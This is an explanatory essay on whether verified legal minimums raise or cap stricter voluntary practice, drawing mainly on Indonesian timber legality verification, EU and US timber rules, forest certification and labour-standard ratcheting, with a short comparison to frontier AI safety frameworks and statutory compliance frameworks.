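# Legal minimums and stricter standards in AI safety: does a verified floor raise practice or cap it?

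## Legal minimums, stricter standards and how third parties verify them

A legal minimum, or legal floor, is the standard that the law requires of every producer or developer it covers. Above-floor practice is anything a firm does that is stricter than the law requires. Many trades have both. An Indonesian sawmill must prove its timber is legal before exporting it, and may also seek a label from a body such as the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), whose voluntary standard goes further. A developer of advanced AI may publish one safety document because a statute requires it and another as its own policy.

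People who study regulation disagree about what a floor does to the practice above it. One possible outcome is a ratchet, in which the floor rises over time, or pulls practice upward, without easily slipping back. Another is a ceiling, in which practice above the floor falls towards it. *Self Interest Can Conserve Forests*, Kleinschmit's 2012 summary of work by the Yale researchers Benjamin Cashore and Michael Stone, presents both as possible results of checking timber for legality alone. Displacement means the loss of above-floor practice because a floor exists. If a company drops a stricter standard because its sales have collapsed, that isn't displacement, since the floor didn't cause the loss.

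### One log, from the stump to a European port

In legality verification, a third party checks that the makers of a traded product complied with the law where it originated. In 2016 Indonesia became the first country to issue licences for legal timber under the European Union's scheme, according to Chatham House's *Forest Policy Assessment Indonesia*. Indonesia's agreement with the European Union (2014, amended in 2015) sets out the procedure in close detail and requires "legal" to cover at least five fields of Indonesian law: the right to harvest, forest operations (including environmental and labour rules), fees and taxes, the rights of other users of the land, and trade and customs.

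Before a company fells trees in a natural forest where it holds an Indonesian state concession, its staff count the standing trees and fix a tag with three detachable parts to each. One part stays on the stump, one travels with the log and one goes into the company's report, which lists the number, species, estimated volume and location of the trees. A district forestry official checks a sample of the entries against the forest. The approved report becomes the basis of an annual work plan, which a provincial official must approve before felling can start. Companies with a good grade under Indonesia's separate standard for sustainable forest management may approve their own plans, which is a small reward for passing a harder test than legality.

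At the landing site, the company measures the log, marks it permanently with the tree's number, attaches a barcode and enters it in a national online database. A government field supervisor inspects a sample and approves the production report. If the supervisor does not act within 48 hours, the company's own registered staff can approve it. District officials compare the declared volume with the quota in the work plan. The company pays its forest fees on that volume and can use the receipt to obtain the transport document that accompanies the log to the mill. These linked records are called the chain of custody.

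At the mill, an official cancels the transport document and checks the delivery against it, using a sample if there are more than 100 logs. The agreement always requires physical traceability up to the first point where timber from different sources mixes, but not always beyond it. Once the logs are sawn, verification relies on the mill's records of what enters each production line and what comes out. The check compares the ratio between the two with a published average. A mill that reports more planks than its logs could yield has probably taken in wood from somewhere else.

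Indonesia's timber auditors check companies rather than following each log. The national accreditation body accredits auditing firms, and each company that wants a legality certificate hires one, according to a briefing note from the European Union (2011). The auditor reviews the company's papers, visits the site and compares its own findings with official inspection reports. The company must fix any non-compliance before it can get the certificate, and the auditor then returns every year or two. The auditor's dependence on the audited company for business is an obvious weakness. Indonesia partly addresses this by giving civil-society groups and individual citizens a formal right to challenge an audit, first with the auditor and then with the accreditation body and the government.

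When the planks are ready for export, an auditing firm authorised to issue licences checks the consignment's paperwork and, if it sees a need, inspects the goods in person. Every supplier must hold a valid certificate or, in cases such as small private woodlots, have signed its own declaration. The volumes in the transport papers must match those in the mill's accounts. If the shipment passes, the firm issues the licence; otherwise it issues a non-compliance report, which halts the goods. The European check is shorter and does not re-examine the forest. An authority in the importing country confirms that a valid licence covers the shipment, looks it up in Indonesia's database if necessary, and may detain the goods if it has doubts.

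Europe therefore relies on a long chain of people whose work it cannot observe. Forest Trends' *Indonesia Timber Legality Risk Dashboard* (2022) reported that the system covered 99 per cent of the country's concession area in 2019, but warned that corruption, particularly at the local level, could undermine it.

### What certification requires and legality does not

Sustainability certification also uses accredited auditors and certificates, but the auditors check the forest against a voluntary standard that is usually stricter than the law. Brown, Schreckenberg and colleagues call legality a much narrower concept than sustainability in *Legal Timber*, a 2008 study of forest verification on five continents. A legality auditor only has to establish that the logger obeyed the law, while a certifier also has to judge whether the use of the forest is ecologically, socially and economically sustainable.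 A logging concession could pass a legality audit but fail certification simply because national law permits too much cutting.

All the major certification schemes also require compliance with national and local law, so a certified forest has nominally passed both a legality check and a check against the scheme's standards. Brown and colleagues doubt that the two checks are interchangeable. Under FSC's principles, certifiers "will not insist on perfection", which is reasonable when awarding a label but would be odd in a court.

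Legality verification has a wider reach than certification. A certifier deals only with firms that apply, but a legality system has to deal with every firm, including those that want to avoid scrutiny, and the state can enforce it by stopping shipments or prosecuting. The geography of the two systems reflects this difference. Brown and colleagues cite an estimate that about 96 per cent of certified forest was in temperate countries, while the push for legality was aimed at countries with weak forest governance, many of them tropical.

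The gap between the two tests depends on the producer country's law, and in Indonesia it is smaller than the word "legal" suggests. The European Union's briefing note lists legal requirements that could also appear in a sustainability standard. Harvest plans for state-owned natural forest must leave out steep slopes, protected habitats and places of religious value, and quotas must follow sustained-yield formulae. The legal test also depends on which laws are included. Brown and colleagues found about 800 forest-related laws, regulations and decrees in Indonesia, and they expected industry to press for a short list and campaigners for a long one. A floor can thus rise or fall without any change to the verification system, because the government has changed the law or the list of laws that auditors check.

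### The timber rules and the AI rules

The European Union set out its approach in the Forest Law Enforcement, Governance and Trade (FLEGT) Action Plan of 2003. The plan centres on voluntary partnership agreements, treaties in which a producer country builds a system like Indonesia's and the EU agrees to admit that country's timber only under licence. Countries choose whether to enter an agreement, but it is binding once both sides have ratified it. In 2008 the US Congress extended the Lacey Act, an old statute against wildlife trafficking, to plants and plant products, which made it an offence to trade in the United States in wood harvested in breach of a foreign country's law. The EU Timber Regulation, which took effect in March 2013, bans illegally harvested timber from the European market and requires importers to collect information on the origin of the wood, assess the risk that it is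 illegal and reduce that risk. A FLEGT licence exempts the importer from this work. An FSC certificate does not, even though it covers more than the licence does, but Preferred by Nature, an organisation that itself certifies forests, considered it an important aid in lowering the risk. Cashore and Stone (2012), in *Can legality verification rescue global forest governance?*, found it puzzling that such a modest demand drew wide coalitions in both rich and poor countries, after far more ambitious plans such as a binding global forest convention.

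Private standards came before legal ones in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A voluntary safety framework is a developer's own policy for managing severe risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, and the developer can change it at will. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, updated December 2025), from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies with such a policy. A developer typically names a dangerous level of capability, tests its models for it, and promises stronger security and safeguards once a model reaches it. Eight of the twelve policies include conditions for halting development, and all twelve include provisions for revising them.

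A compliance framework is the document that a developer publishes to satisfy a statute or code, and regulators can hold the developer to it. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires each large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, how it sets its danger thresholds. The developer therefore writes much of the content that the state then enforces. The same company can have both kinds of document, and readers have to compare them to see whether it has gone beyond the law.

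### Floors and ceilings between governments

In a federal country, a floor can also apply to state lawmakers. Under floor preemption, a national law overrides weaker state laws but allows stricter ones. ChangeLab Solutions, a public-health law organisation, gives the example of the American Clean Water Act, which displaces state pollution standards laxer than the federal one but lets states protect their water better, as states have done. Under ceiling preemption, the national law overrides stricter state laws too. IAPP's *Ceiling or floor* explains that supporters of a ceiling in American privacy law want to spare businesses the cost of complying with different state rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* notes that even where Congress has not explicitly set a ceiling, the Supreme Court has set aside state law for conflicting with Congress's aim of establishing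 one.

Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, rejects the view that federal floors and ceilings are mirror images, one guarding against too little regulation and the other against too much. Buzbee prefers to call a ceiling a "unitary federal choice". Under a floor, state regulators and courts can still act, and may correct a federal standard that has gone out of date. A ceiling shuts them out, so a single institution has to make the right decision at a single moment.

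### Worst, average and best practice

"Does a legal floor raise standards?" is too vague to test because it does not specify whose standards. The worst, average and best practice in the industry can change independently.

Suppose an industry has ten producers, each scored from 0 to 10 on how well it behaves. Two leaders score 9 and the other eight score 2, so the average is 3.4. The government then sets a floor of 5, and all eight laggards rise to exactly 5. The average rises to 5.8 if the leaders stay at 9, but only to 5.0 if they drop to the floor.

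| Situation | Worst | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 2 | 3.4 | 9 |
| Floor of 5, leaders stay | 5 | 5.8 | 9 |
| Floor of 5, leaders drop to it | 5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| Floor of 3, leaders drop to it | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |

In the third row, the industry loses all its above-floor practice, but the average still rises by 1.6 points, so a defender and a critic of the floor could both correctly cite that row. Two leaders lose four points each, which lowers the average across the ten producers by 0.8, while the laggards' gains raise it by 2.4. The fourth row shows when the result differs. If every producer ends up at the floor, the average equals the floor, so a complete collapse of the leaders lowers the average only where the government has set the floor below the old average, here 3.4.

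Verification also affects the calculation. Suppose the leaders drop to a floor of 5, while half of the laggards rise to it and the other half ignore it and stay at 2. The average is then 3.8, hardly better than before, the worst practice has not improved, and nobody exceeds the floor any more.

The right measure depends on the harm. If the concern is total forest loss, it is the average score weighted by area, since a large concession does more damage than a small one. If the concern is a single disastrous failure, it is the score of the worst producer, or of whichever producer handles the most dangerous material. Measuring displacement requires comparing what the leaders did under the law with what they would have done without it, which nobody observes directly. Comparing the best score before and after the law is not enough, because the leaders might have slipped anyway, or might have reached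 10 had the law never passed.

Firms that exceed the legal minimum can fall back to it for different reasons, and each would leave different evidence. In a ceiling by choice, a firm decides that legal compliance is enough, although its customers and competitors have given it no new reason to cut back. The sign would be a change in the firm's own policy. Under market pressure, a firm may be willing to keep exceeding the minimum, but buyers accept proof of legal compliance and stop paying for anything stricter, or rivals who do only the minimum undercut it. Prices, orders and purchasing rules should show this. A ceiling by law is in the text of a statute, but ceiling preemption limits what states can require and does not in itself limit companies. A developer could remain free to score 9 under a national law that forbids every state to require more than 5.

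## The argument that a verified legal minimum raises standards over time

Cashore and Stone argue that legality verification has wide support because its demands are modest, and that its supporters can later sustain a stricter rule. Kleinschmit calls this modest approach "Certification Lite". The argument is a forecast of what a legal floor makes possible, and it depends on several steps, any of which could fail.

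### Certification starts with the best firms

Before legality verification, reformers looked to private certification to raise standards. Cashore, Auld and colleagues (2007), in *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?*, trace certification to the Rio Earth Summit of 1992, where governments failed to agree on a binding forest convention. Environmental groups then appealed directly to wood buyers, who could reward certified forests with orders or higher prices. Campaigners could threaten everyone else with boycotts. Cashore and colleagues thought scholars had paid too little attention to how public policy can help such private schemes. They also wanted reformers to judge a step partly by what it might lead to, including a global "race to the top".

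According to a policy brief from the Scholars Strategy Network, an American association of academics, certifiers should first approve the forestry firms that already face the toughest government rules, quickly and with no extra hurdles. This changes little in those firms' forests. Practices improve when the market for certified products grows and laxer firms upgrade to join it, while regulation removes the very worst performers. If environmental groups instead toughen the private standard for firms that are already highly regulated, those firms tend to walk away from certification. The theory fails if only firms that already met the standard ever join.

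Producers bore most of the costs of certification, and certified wood was hard to trace through long supply chains. Some critics also complained that certification had split the market, with certified wood going to buyers who cared and the rest going elsewhere, and had done little for the forests most at risk.

### The legal route starts with the worst firms

*Does California need Delaware?* (Cashore and Stone, 2014) takes its title from two patterns in the study of trade. The Delaware effect is a race to the bottom, named after the state whose lax company law has drawn a disproportionate number of American firms to incorporate there. In the California effect, which the political scientist David Vogel described, firms that already face strict rules ally with environmental groups to impose those rules on less regulated competitors. Cashore and Stone studied how Indonesia, China and the United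 States came to support legality verification in the 2000s, and found the history consistent with a Delaware effect. But they argued that the coalitions behind this low standard might help make a higher one possible.

Cashore and Nathan, in *Does Transnational Governance Make Weak States Stronger?*, describe the process in two phases. First, governments, firms and campaigners agree on a modest standard, build systems to track legal wood and use them to drive illegal wood out of the market. Then, once tracking is routine, they can raise the standard that all tracked wood must meet.

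The reason for starting low is commercial. A law-abiding firm will support the rule if

price gain + market access > cost of the standard + audits + tracking.

In an invented example, a legal sawmill sells 10,000 cubic metres of wood a year at $300 each. If removing illegal wood from the market raises the price by 5 per cent, the mill earns another $150,000 a year. If audits and tracking cost $60,000, its owner gains $90,000 overall and supports the rule. If the rule also requires better forestry that costs $12 per cubic metre, the owner loses $30,000 overall and opposes it. Cashore and Nathan warn that high standards in the first phase would "knee cap" the whole system for this reason.

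They predict that verification focused on management plans, replanting and waste will change more on the ground than verification that takes on a wide range of environmental and social problems, which they expect to achieve nothing. A country that began with a long list of demands, kept its industry's support and changed practice in the forest would be evidence against this prediction. Indonesia's definition of legality is already broader than "modest" suggests.

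The mill owner's coalition partners have other motives. Campaigners accept the rule because it brings at least a small improvement. Scholars call such an alliance "Bootleggers and Baptists", after the preachers and illegal liquor sellers in the United States who both favoured bans on legal liquor sales. This coalition does not have to persuade shoppers to prefer green products, because the import laws of the United States, the European Union and Australia create the demand.

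The coalition therefore depends on trade. In a brief on Brazil in Cashore's collection *Forest Governance Scholarship for the Real World* (2014), Gabriela Bueno and Benjamin Cashore report that support for legality checks has appeared where the forest industry relies on foreign markets that demand them, and where companies and officials think the checks serve their own interests. Most timber from the Amazon stays in Brazil, but Cashore and Stone argue that the share exported matters less than whether producers see the foreign market as important to their success. This part of the theory would be doubtful if an industry that clearly needed those markets still refused the checks.

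Governments have their own reasons to accept the rule. Many had resisted a forest convention because they did not want outsiders deciding how they used their forests. Legality verification lets them decide what the law says, and it should bring in more tax revenue, since smugglers pay none. A government with a reputation for taking bribes can also point to an independent audit when it looks for trading partners. In return, governments give up some control over the verification process. Indonesia admitted third-party auditors and civil-society monitors, which governments would normally consider an intrusion, because its system had to be credible abroad. Cashore and Nathan compare this to countries letting foreign observers watch their elections. The theory depends on governments seeing this as a good bargain, so it would be false if they rejected outside auditors even when the auditors enforced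 only national law.

The first phase is meant to leave a tracking system in place. Cashore and Stone expect the system to outlast the modest standard it was built for, partly because technology has made tracking much cheaper. This works only if the records describe real logs. Bueno and Cashore cite a 2008 case in which logging companies hacked into Brazil's timber database and changed the entries, laundering 1.7 million cubic metres of illegal logs from the state of Pará. If such fraud were common, a stricter standard would rely on a tracking system that could not enforce the weaker one.

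Cashore and Nathan also expect better tracking to help certification. In a brief on Indonesia in Cashore's collection, Erica Pohnan and Michael Stone suggest counting part of a legality audit towards certification, so that certification costs less for firms that have passed the audit. They insist that the audit should not replace certification. Labelling also poses a technical difficulty because mills must keep certified wood separate from the rest, and Indonesia's system does not always require physical traceability after timber from different sources has mixed. A higher legal floor would not need this separation, because it would apply to all the wood in a mill.

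Removing illegal wood then has to raise prices, as the mill owner hoped. It will not if illegal loggers sell to countries that don't check whether wood is legal, or if buyers switch to other materials rather than pay more for wood, a possibility that Bueno and Cashore acknowledge. If illegal exports fell but prices stayed the same, that would suggest that legal firms had gained little from the bargain, and they would have less reason to keep supporting it.

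The standard can rise only after that. Cashore and Stone argue that raising it will then no longer punish the firms that take part, because every firm will face the same cost and can pass it on. A mill that spends an extra $12 per cubic metre on its own may lose customers to a cheaper rival, but if every mill has to spend it, the market price can rise and consumers pay. Cashore and Nathan write as though consumers would bear the whole cost, which is an overstatement because some consumers can buy less wood.

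It is less clear who would push for the increase. Law-abiding firms joined to get rid of illegal competitors, and by this stage they have done so. Firms that already exceed the minimum might want their competitors to bear the same costs, as in the California effect, but such firms would have to exist and have influence. Governments joined because the rule left them in charge of their own law. That concession also lets them leave the law as it is and protects them from pressure to raise the standard. Cashore and Nathan accept that nobody can predict the second phase, which depends on what firms, officials and campaigners decide.

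This makes the theory hard to refute, because a defender can always reply that the second phase has yet to begin. But Cashore and Nathan have a point when they complain about funders who abandon promising programmes after four or five years. A reasonable test would begin once tracking covered most of the trade and illegal wood had become scarce. If repeated revisions of the law then left the legal standard unchanged or lowered it, the last step would have failed.

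### A standard under constant revision

In *Constructing a Transnational Timber Legality Assurance Regime*, Christine Overdevest and Jonathan Zeitlin treat the European timber rules as an early form of "experimentalist governance", a system in which the participants set provisional goals and revise them as they learn. This approach suits problems that nobody yet knows how to solve and for which no single power can dictate a solution.

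In such a system, central and local bodies first agree on a broad goal, such as legally harvested timber, and on ways to measure progress. The local bodies, which may be public or private, then pursue the goal as they see fit. In exchange for this freedom, they must report their results and submit to a review that compares them with others who tried different methods. Those who make poor progress must show how they are correcting it. A widening group of participants then revises the goals, measures and procedures, and the cycle starts again.

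The European Union's timber agreements contain most of these parts. Each producer country reviews its own laws with civil-society groups and draws up a list of legal requirements that auditors can check. The countries have made different choices. The Republic of Congo wrote separate lists for natural forests and commercial plantations, while Cameroon, which processes a lot of imported wood, concentrated on keeping out its neighbours' illegal timber. A joint committee of European and national officials examines the auditors' reports and recommends changes. The definition of legality can be reviewed periodically, and the agreements come up for renewal and revision every five years.

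Countries and firms may prefer not to join. Overdevest and Zeitlin's answer is the "penalty default", a rule so unattractive to the people it covers that they cooperate to find something better. They see the EU Timber Regulation as one, because its checks burden importers of wood from countries without an agreement but not importers of licensed wood. Countries negotiating agreements had asked for further regulation because they feared that competitors outside the system would undercut them. This is similar to the California effect, but with governments in the place of firms.

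A penalty imposed from abroad can also cause resentment and stop the people who apply a rule from sharing information with those who revise it. Overdevest and Zeitlin think world trade law helps here because it allows countries to restrict imports for environmental reasons but requires them to avoid discrimination and consult their trading partners, which can turn a unilateral rule into a shared one. They also propose that the EU give countries and firms wider market access as they improve, instead of withholding all licences until a whole national system is ready. A country halfway through its reforms would then gain from taking the next step.

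The theory requires a penalty large enough to make reluctant governments negotiate. They would have no reason to do so if wood from countries without agreements entered Europe as easily as before. The reviews also have to lead to changes, so a series of five-yearly renewals that left poor definitions of legality untouched would count against the theory. Even a regime that revised its rules often might not be a ratchet, because nothing in the cycle prevents a revision from lowering the standard. The participants have to push for higher standards, and a wider group could include more loggers as well as more campaigners. How the design has worked in countries such as Ghana and Indonesia is a separate question.

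### Rankings that reset the baseline

Another proposal, for factories, would push standards up more definitely. *Ratcheting Labor Standards* (Sabel, O'Rourke and Fung, 2000) aims to improve working conditions in global supply chains, where it argues that government regulation and voluntary company codes would both fail. Government inspectors would struggle in economies where many workshops are unregistered, and a simple ban on child labour could push children out of factories and into prostitution. Voluntary codes might change practice only at the most exposed brands, and an unscrupulous firm could write a vague code and hire a compliant monitor to praise it.

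Under their scheme, each firm discloses its working conditions, hours and wages to an accredited monitor. The monitor verifies the information and publishes a ranking of firms by current performance and how fast they are improving. Counting improvement gives a poor factory in a poor country a chance to rank well, and shows what rate of progress is feasible at each level of development. Monitors must also publish their methods, so outsiders can tell lenient inspectors from demanding ones.

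Sabel and colleagues expect this to start two competitions. Good employers will look for strict monitors whose approval is credible, and the best monitors will want to work with good employers. After some years, the rankings should contain enough information to set an enforceable minimum based on what firms have achieved, including a minimum rate of improvement. The authorities would then raise the minimum as the leading firms improve. The American nuclear power industry was one of their models because reviewers there judge plants partly on how well they respond to improvements developed at other plants.

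Information alone could matter a good deal. Ayres, in *Monetize Labor Practices*, pointed out that consumers who assume every factory in a poor country is a sweatshop give its owner no reason to treat workers well, because nobody will believe the owner's claims. An independent rating could make those claims credible. Levinson, in *Wishful Thinking*, considered the proposal's account of consumers simplistic and its view of monitoring far too optimistic. *Fung, O'Rourke, and Sabel Reply* maintained that workers' rights cannot advance without the efforts of consumers, campaigners, auditors and companies as well as workers.

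Records of orders and inspection contracts would help settle the dispute. Levinson would be right if badly ranked factories kept their customers, or if most firms chose the most lenient monitor without hurting their reputations. The scheme would also fail if the rankings improved but no authority ever used them to raise the minimum.

Cashore and Stone's first phase can succeed even if no company does more than obey the law, because its purpose is to remove the companies that break it. By contrast, in the scheme of Sabel and colleagues, monitors base the next minimum on the leading firms' performance, so they have no better practice to draw on if those firms fall back to the current minimum.

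## The argument that a legal minimum becomes a ceiling

Cashore and Stone expect the people who back a modest legal rule to support a stricter one later. Critics expect many of them to stop at the modest rule because it already gives them what they wanted. The sociologist Tim Bartley raised this doubt after studying forestry in Indonesia and China. In *Transnational governance and the re‐centered state* (2014), he questioned other scholars' prediction that timber legality laws would strengthen sustainability certification, and argued that the laws could leave less room for private standards. Zeitlin and Overdevest (2021), in *Experimentalist interactions*, take the other side. They describe the dispute as being about whether the laws increase demand for certified wood or lead buyers to want only the cheaper proof that wood is legal.

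### Governments take back the standard

In the late 1990s, policymakers began to treat forest loss mainly as a problem of poor governance and lawbreaking. According to *Imposing legality*, by Myers, Rutt and colleagues, policymakers found legality more concrete than sustainability, which had too many definitions, and hoped legality would be a first step towards sustainability. *Governments Reclaiming Role in Forest Certification*, from the International Union of Forest Research Organizations, describes many governments as taking back a role they had largely left to environmental groups and other private organisations.

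If foreign customs officers check only whether timber was cut legally, a government with weak forest laws sets the standard they enforce. In Cameroon, even the legal rate of logging exceeds estimates of what the forest can sustain, so a flawless legality check would approve overcutting.

A forest law can also be unjust. Myers and colleagues interviewed officials, campaigners and people in the timber industry in Ghana, Indonesia, Vietnam and Europe. People outside government often saw the official idea of legality as imposed on them and as part of a colonial legacy. Forest law in Ghana and Indonesia still centres on large state concessions that supply valuable timber for export. But most timber in both countries is sold at home, largely through informal trade for which neither government has workable rules. Some of Ghana's "illegal" chainsaw millers, who cut logs into planks where the tree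 falls, support local livelihoods in ways that may be sustainable. A score from 0 to 10 is misleading here, because a miller could score badly on legality while taking good care of the forest.

### Ecologically unequal exchange

In *Governing forest supply chains*, Constance McDermott compares two theories of what trade does to the environment. "Trading up" is Vogel's account of the California effect, in which firms under strict rules press for the same rules elsewhere. Alf Hornborg's "ecologically unequal exchange" is about who uses the world's resources and who suffers the damage. When traded goods are counted, the average EU citizen in 2004 caused more than twice the greenhouse gas emissions of the average person worldwide and used roughly twice the land. Hornborg argues that rich countries keep growing by drawing on the resources of poor ones, which are left without the wealth to develop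 their own economies and political institutions.

The ratchet works only if somebody in the producer country demands better forest law. In Hornborg's theory, unequal trade leaves poor countries without a civil society prosperous enough to do so. A trade rule that shifts income from villages to large exporters could therefore weaken the people most likely to push for a higher floor.

McDermott thinks the European timber agreements may be having that effect. About 80 per cent of the wood produced in Indonesia and Ghana goes to domestic markets, and most of it comes from small producers and chainsaw millers. The agreements cover this wood as well as exports. Many of these producers have no formal title to their land or trees, and many who do cannot cope with the permit system. Legality verification adds more paperwork, and in Indonesia producers are expected to pay the private auditors. Large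 companies and intensive plantations can meet these requirements much more easily.

Raising the floor would not solve this problem, and could make it worse by giving small producers more to prove. Defenders of the theory of unequal exchange would rather see Europe consume less and help small businesses that sell locally. McDermott also criticises their theory for ignoring the possibility that trade spreads benefits as well as harms, and compares the theories to explore their logic, not to measure results.

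Neither Bartley's doubt nor Hornborg's theory explains exactly how practice above the floor would shrink. It could happen in at least four ways, which need different remedies.

### Buyers accept legality as good enough

A sustainability certificate gives a retailer evidence of good forestry and some assurance that the wood is legal. Many retailers may have been paying mainly for the assurance of legality.

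Suppose a furniture retailer can buy ordinary wood at $300 per cubic metre or certified wood at $330. The retailer values the risk of a scandal over illegal logging at $40 per cubic metre for ordinary wood and at nothing for certified wood. Ordinary wood therefore costs $340 with the risk included, so the retailer buys certified wood. Then the producer country introduces legality checks, which add $5 to the price of ordinary wood but cut the risk to $10. Ordinary wood now costs $315 with the risk included, so the retailer stops buying certified wood, even though the certified forest is as well managed as before.

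Those who expect a ratchet point out that the law can also make certificates more useful. *The Lacey Act bringing public governance back in*, a 2009 blog post on the American timber law, suggested that producers would have a reason to certify if the authorities accepted certificates as proof of legality. Suppose the retailer has to spend $30 per cubic metre investigating the origin of ordinary wood, but only $5 if the wood is certified. With $10 of risk remaining, ordinary wood costs $340 and certified wood $335, so the retailer keeps buying certified wood.

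Zeitlin and Overdevest report that timber importers can use certificates as evidence of legality in the European Union, the United States, Australia and Japan, but that only South Korea's detailed standards officially recognise the two main international schemes as such evidence. The Australian government proposed treating certified wood as automatically compliant, but the Senate rejected the idea after campaigners warned of fraud in certification. The certification schemes rewrote their standards to cover trade and customs law, which made their certificates more useful to importers. Barber and Canby (2018), in *Assessing the Timber Legality Strategy in Tackling Deforestation*, argue that the new laws encouraged companies to make voluntary commitments as well as to comply.

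The two sides may be describing different kinds of law. A certificate saves importers work if they have to investigate for themselves, but not if the producer country issues a licence that Europe accepts without further investigation. If buyers cared only about legal risk, certification should therefore survive best in countries without a licensing system and decline in countries like Indonesia that have one. Growth in the total area of certified forest, which Zeitlin and Overdevest cite against Bartley, cannot by itself show whether that is happening.

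### Large companies shape the floor and then defend it

Cashore and Stone's argument depends on large, law-abiding companies supporting the first legal standard, but these companies may support only a standard they already meet.

Imagine a country where one company produces 100,000 cubic metres of timber a year and many family mills produce 500 each. The company already keeps good records but cuts too many young trees. It lobbies for a law that requires detailed records and annual audits but doesn't change the cutting rules. Compliance costs the company $50,000 a year, or 50 cents per cubic metre. It costs each family mill $5,000, or $10 per cubic metre, and several of them close. The company takes over their customers. Campaigners later propose a limit on cutting young trees, which would cost the company $8 per cubic metre, or $800,000 a year. The company now has a larger share of the industry,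 and it can show the minister its clean audits when it opposes the limit.

Companies can also try to weaken the law that the auditors check. McDermott reasons that enforcing legality could give governments an incentive to relax their forest laws, at least in the short term, so that more producers pass. A strict law costs industry very little while nobody enforces it. Once auditors check compliance, each requirement adds to the costs of companies that had ignored the law, which gives them a reason to lobby against it. McDermott does not claim that this has happened, and considers the effect on the content of forest law uncertain.

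The ratchet's defenders argue that the California effect works because large companies have influence. Campaigners also take part in the timber agreements, so companies don't draft them alone. McDermott accepts that the negotiations in Indonesia and Ghana, helped by European aid money, may have given local people more say. But it is unclear how long that will last once the negotiations end and the system is running.

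The California effect also needs influential firms that are already well above the floor. If the drafters set the floor at the biggest firms' existing practice, as in the invented example, none of those firms can push for a higher floor that would impose costs only on the others.

### Campaigners lose their easiest argument

"This table is made from stolen wood" is an effective slogan because few people defend theft and a journalist can check the claim against a permit.

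Suppose a company clears 5,000 hectares of natural forest for a plantation. It has a valid permit, and its timber carries a legality licence. Campaigners ask a European retailer to stop selling the wood, and the retailer shows them the licence. The campaigners now have to persuade customers that the foreign government was wrong to grant the permit. The government sides with the company and accuses the campaigners of insulting a country that has done everything Europe asked.

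Legality rules have a gap when it comes to timber from cleared forest. Forest Trends pointed out in 2013 that wood identified as legal might still come from natural forest that had been turned into commercial concessions, sometimes with questionable rights to the land. In *Commodifying legality*, a study of Indonesia, Setyowati and McDermott (2016) found that international buyers wanted a "legality" label that was the same whoever had cut the tree. They argued that reducing forest governance to a short list of rules and a private audit risked hiding corruption and disputes over land ownership. Myers and colleagues add that governments can easily present people with other ideas of legality as immoral or criminal. A buyer in Europe may then regard a villager as a thief for taking a tree he considers his own.

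Indonesian campaigners continued to speak out, however. In March 2014, about five years after the country introduced its legality verification system (SVLK, in its Indonesian abbreviation), the Anti Forest-Mafia Coalition, a group that included WWF-Indonesia, Indonesia Corruption Watch and the environmental network WALHI, published its own evaluation, *SVLK flawed* (2014). A public standard gave the campaigners something definite to test. The European Union had also staked its reputation on the system, so criticism from Indonesia could embarrass officials in Brussels.

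This answers only part of the worry. Complaining that auditors have passed illegal wood is easier than complaining that the law permits too much, and it can even strengthen the idea that only legality matters. Campaigns that persuaded large buyers to refuse wood everybody agreed was legal would be better evidence that a legal minimum does not become a ceiling.

### Governments punish stricter private demands

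A foreign buyer can ask for more than the law requires, but the supplier has to live with the government that makes the law.

Suppose a furniture chain tells a logging company to stay off any land that villagers claim. The company holds a state licence for 10,000 hectares, and villagers claim 2,000 of them. The forestry ministry doesn't recognise the claim. When the company leaves the 2,000 hectares unlogged, the ministry decides that the company has failed to use its licence and gives the land to a competitor. The competitor logs it, and other companies learn not to accept the chain's terms.

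The conflict in this example is close to a real one. The FSC requires companies to respect the customary rights of local communities, while the Indonesian government has granted forest land to companies without recognising those communities' claims. Maechler (2020), in *Regulating Globalisation*, a review of Bartley's later book, explains that auditors often face such conflicts and that the domestic rule usually prevails. This does not require a ban on the FSC. Outright limits on stricter standards are easier to find in other trades, such as organic food and soy. A law can also discourage strict promises by making companies liable for breaking them, because weaker promises then carry less legal risk.

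Supporters of the ratchet have some reason to expect less hostility from governments. Legality verification leaves governments in charge of their own law, and Indonesia rewards companies that do well under its separate standard for sustainable forestry. But that standard belongs to the Indonesian state. Overdevest and Zeitlin's examples of governments that encourage private certification come mostly from countries that import wood, while the power to take away a logging licence lies with the exporting government. That government may reward firms for exceeding the law in ways it has chosen and still object when a foreign retailer sets the stricter standard.

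### Why a ceiling might be desirable

Bartley did not think it would be entirely bad if legality overtook certification. His later research on what private standards had achieved helps explain why. In 1990 the Rainforest Alliance, an American environmental group, certified the teak plantations of Perum Perhutani, Indonesia's state forestry company on Java, as well managed. By 2001, violence between the company's armed guards and villagers had become impossible to ignore, and the Rainforest Alliance suspended the certificates. The company later disarmed its forest guards and began to share production with villagers, and several of its forests regained certification. But Bartley notes in *Rules without Rights* that villagers still had little control over the land.

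A second case in the book comes from a factory in southern China run by Yue Yuen, the world's largest manufacturer of athletic shoes. The company supplied Nike and Adidas, whose auditors checked it against private codes of conduct. Its managers at first falsified records, but under continued scrutiny they replaced toxic glues and gave workers somewhere to take complaints. Yue Yuen exceeded the legal minimum in some respects, and people working in corporate responsibility praised it for going "beyond compliance". But it had not been making the social insurance payments that Chinese law required, and when workers discovered this in 2014, more than 40,000 of them went on strike for ten days.

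Bartley concludes that private rules for land and labour have done more than nothing but have mostly failed to produce meaningful sustainability or fairness. Losing private certificates to a legal minimum may therefore do less harm than it appears to. In the invented industry of ten producers, the two leaders scored 9 before the law. If that was only their certified score and their real practice was a 4, a well-enforced floor of 5 would improve even the leaders, but a critic who counted lost certificates would record the improvement as a loss. This argument works only if the law is better enforced than the private standard was. Elliott (2013), in *Legality, Criminality and Agency Beyond the State*, warns that systems for tracking timber are a form of auditing and cannot replace police and prosecutors.

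Another argument is about democracy. Foreign retailers answer to their shareholders and customers, and certifiers to their members and clients, not to voters in the villages where the trees grow. Suppose an elected government decides, after a long public debate, to let poor farmers clear some forest. If the few foreign companies that buy most of the country's crops refuse anything grown on newly cleared land, they in effect cancel the decision, and the farmers cannot vote against them as they can against their government.

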